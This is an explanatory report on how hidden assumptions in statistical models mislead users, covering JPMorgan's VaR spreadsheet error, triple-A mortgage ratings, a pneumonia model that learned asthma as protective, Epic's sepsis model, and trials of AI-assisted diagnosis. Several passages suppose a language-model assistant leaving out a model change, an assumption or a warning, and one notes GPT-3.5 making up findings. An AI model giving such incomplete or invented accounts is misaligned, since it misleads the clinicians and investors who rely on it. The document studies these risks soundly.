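P(loss in one day > VaR) = 0.05.

With a value at risk (VaR) of $100 million, a bank should lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 20. To calculate the figure, a model estimates from past data how prices move, applies those movements to the bank's current positions, and finds the loss that only 5% of the results exceed. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ, VaR is 1.645σ. VaR doesn't show how large losses could be on the worst 5% of days. It also depends on the model, so a bank can halve its VaR by changing the model while keeping the same positions.

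JPMorgan's chief investment office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. In January 2012, the office's rising VaR helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit. A new model for the office was nearly ready. According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank raised its firmwide limit because it expected the new model to produce a lower VaR. A US Senate subcommittee later reported that the change of model cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million.

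The fall was not suspicious in itself. The bank's staff believed that the old model overstated the risk, and a more accurate model can legitimately give a lower figure. But the new one ran on spreadsheets that people filled in by copying and pasting, and one of the formulas was wrong. Dear Analyst, a podcast about spreadsheets, quotes the description in the bank's own task force report of an error in calculating relative changes in hazard rates and correlations. (A hazard rate is the rate at which the model expects a borrower to default.) The modeller meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

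- intended: (new − old) / [(new + old) / 2]
- in the spreadsheet: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a hazard rate rose from 1.8% to 2.2%, the intended formula would give a change of 20%, but the spreadsheet would give 10%. The error halved every change, so the market looked half as volatile as it was. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that the task force found that this lowered the VaR.

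It is harder to tell how much the formula error lowered the VaR. In April 2012 the bank published a VaR of $67 million for the office's first quarter, and in May, after going back to the old model, it restated the figure as $129 million. The error may not account for the whole difference, because the two models differed in other ways too. The task force also could not establish whether the error had affected every instrument or when it had entered the spreadsheet.

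### Who saw which number

GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* gives the office's published VaR as $60 million for early 2011 and $67 million for early 2012, a rise of about 12%. The restated 2012 figure, which used the old measure, was 115% higher than the 2011 figure. An investor who compared the two published numbers in April would have concluded that the office was taking only slightly more risk than a year earlier.

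If losses followed a normal distribution, a portfolio with a VaR of $129 million would lose $129 million or more about once a month, while one with a VaR of $67 million would lose that much about once in five years. The second portfolio would have a standard deviation of about $41 million, so a $129 million loss would be 3.2 standard deviations from zero.

The bank left investors to assume that both figures came from the same model, when a footnote could have corrected them. In a letter described in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure* (2013), the bank said it had no duty to disclose the change before May. Its finance chief, Douglas Braunstein, argued that the change was interim and that the bank had reversed it by the time it filed its quarterly report. That may be a sound reading of securities law, but it doesn't help anyone who had relied on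 the April figure.

People inside the bank were much better placed to question the VaR. Those who approved the higher limit knew that a new model was about to lower the VaR, and the bank's model reviewers could have tested the spreadsheet before they approved it. For them, the hidden assumption was only that the formula did what the modeller intended. An executive could not have noticed the error from the VaR alone, but the VaR halved within days while the portfolio was growing, which was a strong reason to ask for an explanation. The task force concluded that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told".

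The VaR was only one of the warnings. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012. Staff and managers saw many of these breaches and let the trades continue, so a correct VaR might have changed nothing. It might equally have forced the traders to reduce their positions, since the office's VaR had put the bank over its limit.

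Even a correct VaR would have been a poor guide to the eventual loss of about $6.2 billion, 48 times the restated figure. A one-day VaR covers a single day, but the loss built up over several months. Both models were also based on the assumption that the bank could sell at roughly the current price, when the office's positions were so large that selling them would have moved the market. Comparing the two models would not have exposed this shared assumption.

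When the task force published its findings in January 2013, a committee of JPMorgan Chase's board recommended that directors receive more systematic reports on model risk, model approval and the setting of limits (*Form 8-K*, 2013). The filing cautions that regulators might select different facts and draw different conclusions. That caution matters because the task force consisted of the bank's own managers. The Senate subcommittee was considerably harsher about what the bank had told investors and regulators.

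### Triple-A mortgage securities

A credit rating is an even shorter summary than a VaR. Before 2008, banks bought thousands of mortgages, pooled them, and sold slices of the income to investors. Losses fell first on the lowest slice and reached the top one only when the slices beneath it were exhausted. Rating agencies, mainly Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), estimated how likely each slice was to suffer losses and expressed the result in a few letters. The top slices usually received triple-A, the same rating as the safest government bonds.

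The estimate depends less on how often an average borrower defaults than on whether borrowers default at the same time. Suppose a pool has 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top slice loses money only if more than 15 of them default. (The example ignores whatever the lender recovers by selling the houses.) If the defaults are independent, the chance of more than 15 is about 1 in 27,000.

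Now suppose that house prices hold up in nine cases out of ten, and 3% of loans default, but that in the tenth case prices fall across the country and 23% default. The average is unchanged, since 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%. But the top slice now loses money almost every time prices fall, or about one time in ten. The correlation between any two loans' defaults is still small. It equals the variance of the default rate divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate:

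(0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18²) / (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.08.

An analyst who rounded a correlation of 0.08 to zero would understate the top slice's risk by a factor of more than 2,000.

Historical data can make this mistake easy. If the records cover only years when prices did not fall, they show a default rate of 3% and no correlation.

| What the analyst assumes | Average default rate | Chance that the top slice loses money |
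|---|---|---|
| Prices may fall nationally, one time in ten | 5% | About 1 in 10 |
| Same average rate, independent defaults | 5% | About 1 in 27,000 |
| Rate from good years only, independent defaults | 3% | Less than 1 in 10 million |

More records from the same years would not help, because predicting defaults in a national fall from data without one is extrapolation.

Banks then pooled slices from many mortgage pools into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sliced those too. Suppose each lower slice has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, it is practically impossible for more than half of 100 such slices to fail, but if the slices all fail together when national house prices fall, the chance of that happening is 10%. Buying slices from Florida, Nevada and Ohio therefore protects an investor against a local slump, but not against a national one.

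The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, described a Moody's model that ran each loan through 1,250 scenarios. House prices rose by an average of about 4% a year across these scenarios, and the model gave little weight to a sharp national fall. The rating agencies had little data on how high-risk mortgages performed, and little from any period of stagnant or falling house prices. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), an economic study of the later downgrades of mortgage securities, lists overreliance on models that ignored economy-wide correlation between defaults as one of the main causes, though it calls its evidence for this anecdotal. According to the commission, the agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006.

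### Hidden from investors, known to analysts

An investor who saw only "AAA" could not tell which row of the table it came from. The rating did not show the correlation, the years the data covered, or what would happen to the security if prices fell nationally. Large investors had analysts who could have asked about these or analyzed the loans in a pool themselves. Many smaller investors relied on the rating to avoid having to do that work.

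*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the same Senate subcommittee, found that analysts at Moody's and S&P knew about lax lending, unsustainable house prices and mortgage fraud. Both agencies issued public warnings from as early as 2003, yet continued to give inflated ratings until July 2007. An investor could therefore have read an agency's warning about the mortgage market and its triple-A rating for a mortgage security, but nothing in the rating would have connected the two.

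This suggests another explanation, that the main problem was incentives rather than a hidden assumption. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could choose the most generous agency. *Credit Rating Crisis* found some support for this, because slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later. But more than 80% of slices had ratings from two or three agencies, which left less room for banks to shop for a generous one. Agencies that share an assumption will agree with one another, much as analysis agents on the same language model tend to make the same choice. An investor could easily have taken a second triple-A as independent confirmation.

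The two explanations are compatible. Commercial pressure gave the agencies a reason to keep using convenient assumptions, and the form of the rating made it hard for investors to notice them. Better reporting to investors would have addressed only the second problem.

### Where an assistant would come in

Some financial risk software now has a language-model interface. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, has added an assistant called Aladdin Copilot to Aladdin, the system it sells to other institutions for managing portfolios and their risks.

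Suppose an investor in April 2012 could have asked an assistant whether JPMorgan's investment office was taking more risk than a year before. Working from the bank's published figures, it might have answered that VaR had risen modestly, from $60 million to $67 million. An assistant inside the bank, with access to the model's change log, could have improved on any printed report by mentioning that the VaR model had changed in January. Whether it did would depend on how its developer had set it up or whether somebody asked.

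The older cases can't show how often people would ask questions or what they would do with the answers. In the loan experiment, participants who could question a GPT-4 agent caught very few of the underlying model's mistakes, but they were not professionals.

Evidence on consumers is easier to find but harder to interpret. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% reported losing more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The figure relies on people's own accounts of why they lost money. Someone who bought shares on a chatbot's suggestion just before the market fell would count, even if the advice had been reasonable. The figure also leaves out gains from good advice. Pearl.com may have a commercial interest in the result,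 since people who distrust chatbots may turn to professionals. Most importantly, the survey is weak evidence about risk and portfolio systems, because a chatbot that gives general advice about money usually has no underlying statistical model whose assumptions it could hide.

Lawsuits are no better as a measure. American Banker's *Regulators’ guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a count by Gallagher Re and MIT in which American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. These lawsuits cover much more than financial losses, and almost any count related to generative AI will show enormous growth if it starts in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

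To trace a loss to a plain-language interface, an investigator would need to establish what the user asked, what analysis the reply was based on, what the reply left out, and whether the missing information would have changed the user's decision. JPMorgan's task force could reconstruct the spreadsheet error because the bank had kept the files and emails and had lost enough money to justify months of work. An assistant's logs could make this work easier if the bank keeps both the logs and the version of the language model that wrote the reply. Banks will rarely investigate smaller losses as thoroughly, so a lack of documented cases would be weak evidence that interfaces do no harm.

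### What American supervisors ask of banks

American bank supervisors had addressed hidden assumptions before JPMorgan changed its model. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk. They asked banks to document every model in enough detail for people unfamiliar with it to understand its limitations and main assumptions. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed.

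The 2011 guidance also covered summaries. It described a model as having input, processing and reporting components, the last of which turns estimates into useful business information. A plain-language interface could count as the reporting component. The guidance warned that decision-makers and modellers often have different backgrounds and may read the same report differently, and it favoured reports that give a range of estimates under different assumptions. A reply with only a single VaR figure would fall short of that advice.

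Guidance of this kind does not ensure that reviewers catch errors. It had been in force for nearly ten months when JPMorgan's reviewers approved the new VaR model. They had a process for finding errors and limitations, but still approved a set of spreadsheets with a wrong formula.

The agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had adopted it in 2017. They also withdrew the OCC's handbook on model risk management, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as tailored to each bank's size, complexity and use of models. The new guidance still discusses testing,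 validation, monitoring and governance, including for models bought from vendors.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank adds an assistant to its VaR system, the guidance therefore applies to the VaR model but not to the language model that selects which of its results to mention. An agent that builds a new model for each question is also out of scope, but a regression it writes might be in scope if the bank used the regression for an important decision, and nobody would have had the chance to validate it first.

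The new definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets". JPMorgan's VaR calculation would almost certainly still qualify as a model, since it applied statistical theory to market data. But the mistake was a division in a spreadsheet cell, and a bank that sorted its files by how complicated they looked could exclude the file containing such a mistake.

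The agencies have reasons for the lighter approach. A practice that suits a bank with thousands of models may be wasteful for one with a dozen, and they expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Detailed rules for language models written in early 2026 would also have become outdated quickly. But banks have to work out for themselves what to require of an assistant, which is American Banker's main complaint. Other banking law still applies to these systems, but it was the model-risk guidance that dealt specifically with assumptions and how to report them.

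The guidance is voluntary, even for the models it covers. According to the OCC, it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. In April the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, which could lead to something more specific. Until then, banks can largely decide for themselves whether a loan officer's AI assistant has to mention that its underlying model was built on data that include no recession.

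## Cases from medicine

In the mid-1990s, medical researchers found a dangerous pattern in a model of pneumonia deaths before any hospital used the model to decide on treatment, whereas JPMorgan worked out what was wrong with its spreadsheet only after losing billions of dollars.

### How asthma came to look protective

The researchers wanted to predict each pneumonia patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount, neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler standard method. (Here the AUC measures how well predicted risk separates patients who died from survivors.)

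Another program learned if-then rules that people could read, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment was very effective. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

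Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if treated at home, and that intensive care cuts this to 6%. Among all the pneumonia patients, about 11% died, which is the only real figure in this example. A model fitted on the records would predict 6% for a patient with asthma, and a narrator could write: "This patient's risk of dying is 6%, about half the average." A clinician deciding whom to admit would then send the patient home, where the risk is 20%. The prediction is right only while hospitals keep giving these patients intensive care, so using it to withhold that care makes it wrong.

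The model estimates the risk under past treatment, but the decision depends on the risk without hospital care. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana noted that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care and don't decide who gets that care.

The researchers could have corrected what the neural networks had learned about asthma, for example by retraining them without that input. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct that by changing a single number.

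### What a readable model revealed

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible but still readable model to data on 14,199 of these patients:

log-odds of dying = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each fⱼ is a graph of how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. The software fits both to the data. The model has only 46 inputs and ten pairs, so a doctor can look at every part of it. Being readable did not make it less accurate on these data. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which average many decision trees and are hard to read.

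The asthma graph showed lower risk, and an expert could delete or redraw it. Other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern. Caruana later wrote in a meeting abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody knew, because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about chest pain.

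The graphs helped because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They would have had more trouble with a medically plausible distortion. For example, predicted risk stopped rising at about age 85, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether this was due to treatment, other illnesses or a failure of the model. Repairing a graph is also partly guesswork. If nearly all patients with asthma received intensive care, the data cannot show their risk without it, so the expert has to supply a figure.

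Larger models are harder to inspect. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with 3,956 inputs. For each of three patients, they showed only the six inputs that added most to the risk. A narrator that made a similar selection for a pneumonia patient might mention youth and normal blood pressure but leave out asthma. Most clinicians would be suspicious of "low risk, partly because of asthma" but not of "low risk, mainly because of age."

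### Epic's sepsis model in Michigan

Nobody used the pneumonia networks on patients, but hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model that Epic, the medical-records company, released in 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

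*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%. But it produced alerts in 18% of hospitalisations, and only about one in eight of these involved sepsis. If staff had re-examined patients at every alert, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

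The two sets of figures differ partly because they measure different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers objected to how Epic's analysis timed the onset of sepsis and to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, but did not consider the analysis wrong. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Its score could therefore rise because a doctor had already begun to suspect an infection, which may improve measured accuracy but gives that doctor no new information. A hospital could not have learned any of this from Epic's AUC alone.

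Michigan's figure does not hold everywhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external tests of the model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital would have had to test the model on its own patients to learn where in this range the model's AUC fell there.

Even a summary written for professionals misreported the Michigan result. Hospital Pharmacy Europe said that the manufacturer had claimed to identify 76 to 83% of sepsis cases and that the study had found 63%. These numbers are AUCs, not shares of cases. A pharmacist who read the article would have thought the model missed about a third of cases, when it missed two thirds.

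### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that uses a more flexible method and that hospitals can adjust to their own records. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Epic also changed the outcome the model predicts to a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, setting the alert threshold at each so that the model would catch 60% of cases.

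| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Alerted patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | Cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 | 20% |

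The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four, and the new version did better at each. But most alerts were still false because sepsis is rare.

The last column is easy to overlook. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count available. If these cases count as missed, the share of sepsis cases caught in Michigan falls from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.70).

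A patient with a sepsis score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but would be well below the threshold at Emory. If an assistant reported only "a sepsis score of 20 out of 100", the number would be correct, but a doctor who had moved from one hospital to the other could easily misjudge it.

Some of the improvement may be an artefact of how the study defined sepsis. It counted a case only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt them to do. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that any effect of this kind was small. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts save lives. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

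### Physicians and planted errors

Besides risk scores, doctors increasingly consult language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested whether doctors notice when a language model is wrong. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

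| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Three physicians who did not know which advice a participant had received scored the answers. The averages cover all six cases, although both groups received the same advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger.

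Despite 20 hours of training, physicians in the trial did clearly worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether training helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so physicians who received flawed advice may or may not have done worse than they would have alone.

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions in a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews. The 27 radiologists believed that an AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When they were wrong, this fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for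 very experienced ones. The radiologists saw only a category, with no argument for it, so the result may not carry over to a language model's written advice.

### Trials in which advice helped

Studies that plant errors in an assistant's advice can show how vulnerable doctors are to those errors, but not whether doctors are better off with an assistant, because the researchers decide how often it is wrong. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, without planting errors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with access to the assistant's suggestions assigned at random. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant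 and 62.3% without it.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first-choice diagnoses agreed with it. The assistant also produced suggestions in the background for the other consultations. Doctors who never saw them still gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because hard cases mislead both people and software. Overreliance on the advice therefore explains at most the remaining 17 points, and that difference was not statistically significant.

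The benefit may be smaller in a real clinic. Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases and did not let doctors look anything up, which put the unassisted group at a disadvantage. One of the three researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians, some of whom could use a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model either did not ask for its best advice or disregarded it. Cusacovich and colleagues cite a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved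 decisions about patient care, and newer evidence that the gains may depend on training.

### Errors a doctor could catch

All these trials tested whether doctors would notice a wrong diagnosis or rating. A doctor could in principle catch such an error by comparing the advice with the patient's symptoms, test results or image. But nothing in the file of a pneumonia patient with asthma contradicts the 6% risk. To see the problem, a doctor would have to know how hospitals had treated the earlier patients in the data. The sepsis score likewise depended on a definition of sepsis that no patient's chart contains.

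The trials therefore don't show how often doctors would notice a hidden assumption. A course that teaches them to check a language model's facts might not help, since the facts in a sentence about the 6% are correct. But doctors who saw asthma listed as a reason for low risk might do better than the physicians in Pakistan, because the claim conflicts with something they know well. Researchers could settle this by giving physicians accurate summaries of the pneumonia model's predictions, with or without a sentence about past treatment, and recording which patients they admit.

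### What the FDA asks of medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information such as symptoms and individual test results. It must support a health professional's judgment instead of directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

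The FDA interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 6, 2026, and reissued on January 29. It was still the current version in September. To meet the criterion on independent review, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the intended users and patients
- the inputs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, with enough detail about the data for a clinician to judge whether they represent the clinician's own patients
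- for each patient, relevant facts and unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values

The third item would help a clinician recognise when a model is extrapolating to a different kind of patient. The fourth would cover corrupted readings like those that language-model judges overlooked in the electricity forecasts. But the first three can go in the product's labelling, which a busy clinician may never open. The FDA also advises developers to put the most relevant information first, to avoid overloading the reader.

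One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. Despite the large dataset and a summary of performance, it fails the test because clinicians cannot see which inputs it uses, how the cases were distributed among sites and groups of patients, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

The FDA also warns that automation bias increases when there is no time to consider other information, so it classes software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official added that some alerts may qualify for the exemption if they leave enough time for review. It is therefore less clear whether a model that warns several hours ahead counts as a device.

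The 2026 version is more lenient about single risk scores. An older FDA chart listed them among the outputs that make software a device. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements against software that gives one score, if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

A model like the one for pneumonia could benefit from this change, if the FDA did not consider the decision to admit a patient too urgent for it to apply. Its developer could describe the patients, list the 46 inputs and report the AUC. The recommended items don't include an account of how past treatment affected the recorded outcomes, so a developer could follow them all without mentioning intensive care. A clinician would be most likely to notice that effect from a list of the variables behind each prediction, if the list included asthma.

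American bank supervisors left generative AI out of their model-risk guidance, but the FDA applies the same standard to language models as to other software. At the March briefing, the official said that a product based on a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables clinicians to review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA's guidance says that some developers may need to test this with users. When asked what kind of test would be adequate, the official said the FDA had no specific recommendations.

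## Ways to make assumptions visible, and how well they work

The FDA did not specify how a developer should test whether people can judge the basis of a recommendation. Researchers have run such tests on many interfaces. They often measure how much less people rely on wrong advice, but that measure alone can make a harmful design look good.

### Less reliance and better reliance

Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A manager follows 72 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones, and does the opposite for the rest, so 78 decisions are correct (72 right answers followed and 6 wrong ones rejected). A general warning makes the manager warier, and they follow only 56 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Overreliance has fallen, but only 66 decisions are now correct (56 right answers followed and 10 wrong ones rejected).

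*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured both sides of this trade-off. 400 American crowdworkers answered law-school entrance questions and estimated quantities, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time. One group saw ordinary advice. The others saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it, had its least certain words highlighted, or argued for an answer without stating it. On the law questions, highlighting and leaving the answer unstated helped people resist wrong advice, but also seemed to make them follow right advice less often. No version significantly improved accuracy. After seeing the advice, people got 46% of the law questions right. They would have scored 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either their first answer or the advice was right.

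The study's main measure was a ratio:

share of right advice followed / share of wrong advice followed.

Only the reminder significantly raised the ratio, and only on the law questions. With three designs and two tasks, there is roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one such result even if none of the designs works. The ratio can also rise when decisions get worse, as it does for the manager above, from 0.90 / 0.70 ≈ 1.29 to 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.40. So a buyer needs to see both shares and know how often the advice is right.

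### Reporting the choices behind an analysis

Some remedies apply to the analysis itself, before anyone puts it into prose. An interface can state the estimand, for example "the difference in return rates between patients who took a call and those who did not". A manager who reads this beside a recommendation to hire nurses may notice that the two don't match. Zhang and Coston found that stating the purpose of an analysis also helps the software choose the right estimand.

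An interface can also list who was left out of the data. These exclusions can matter as much as any modelling choice, as they did when researchers tested Epic's second sepsis model in Michigan.

The interface could run the alternative specifications and show the spread of results next to the result it chose, perhaps with a measure of how unusual that result is, such as the m-value. Agents have made this easy. But a wide spread may lead a manager to dismiss a sound result, and a narrow one may falsely reassure them if every specification has the same confounding. Nobody appears to have tested whether managers make better decisions when they see the spread.

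### Letting a language model look for problems

A language model can also look for hidden problems in the underlying model. TalkToEBM, an early tool for this by Lengerich and colleagues, gives GPT-4 the graphs of a readable model one at a time, asks it for anything abnormal, and then asks for a ranked list. For the pneumonia model, GPT-4 listed six factors. Besides the impossible albumin values and the odd creatinine pattern, it flagged a drop in predicted risk for patients with heart rates of 170 to 200, though such rates normally mean greater danger.

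One of the six was probably a false alarm. GPT-4 flagged as surprising that risk fell as blood pressure rose, but low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in pneumonia. It did not list asthma, the best-known flaw in models of these patients. Lengerich and colleagues gave examples but no success rate. When they asked an older model, GPT-3.5, for surprises without giving it a model to examine, it made up five, including a lower death rate for smokers.

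Liu and Yang (2026) reported a much stricter test in November 2026, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, by enough to turn a 40% risk into about 20%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added an abrupt jump in risk. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, without being told which had flaws. It could only submit invented patients and read the predictions.

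The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on the same audited model, the one with the smallest reversal. The median audit took 16 minutes. A reversed risk factor is the same kind of error as asthma appearing protective, so these results are good evidence that a recent language model can catch such errors.

However, the prompt named the three kinds of flaw, and a script written to find them caught all 24. GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms, reporting at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures were real but small problems, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something the program could not find in the model. A hospital would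 therefore want software to test each report before a person reads it, which is feasible because the test needs only the model's predictions.

GPT-6 Astra was much less reliable at finding new medical knowledge. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight original models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. If an assistant presented such relationships as insights, most of them would be noise.

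An audit of this kind would not necessarily help the hospital manager either. In their prompt, Liu and Yang asked for effects that contradict medical knowledge, groups with unexpected risks and jumps with no clinical basis. But most people expect follow-up calls to help, so a model in which the calls reduce readmissions by 12 points looks reasonable.

### Warnings from outside the language model

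At the next stage, a language model writes the prose and may leave out a warning. Ordinary software can instead compute the warning and print it above the text, for example "No ward in the data made more than 15 calls a week". A range check like this would have caught the corrupted electricity forecasts, and a separate message about the odd combination of rooms helped people in the apartment-price experiments.

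No published experiment seems to have tested such a warning above a language model's answer. The closest is a study of *VArify* (2026), a food-science assistant that shows retrieved evidence as a graph before it reveals its answer. One participant inspected the graph first, as the designers intended. Another found the order confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the control that revealed the answer. A warning should therefore be short and make clear what the reader should do with it.

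Warnings should also be rare. In the earlier example, only nine of an assistant's 36 warnings were justified, because it also warned about 30% of the sound answers. If it warned about just 5% of those, it would give 13.5 warnings per 100 answers (9 + 0.05 × 90), and two thirds of them would be justified. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* cautions that people who see its reminder, the same sentence under every answer, may learn to ignore it.

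The software could run a causal check whenever a reply recommends an action, so that the manager would not have to think to ask for one. The check could use a second prompt like the one that restored causal caution in Okumura's tests. It would also need to approve answers based on good randomised trials.

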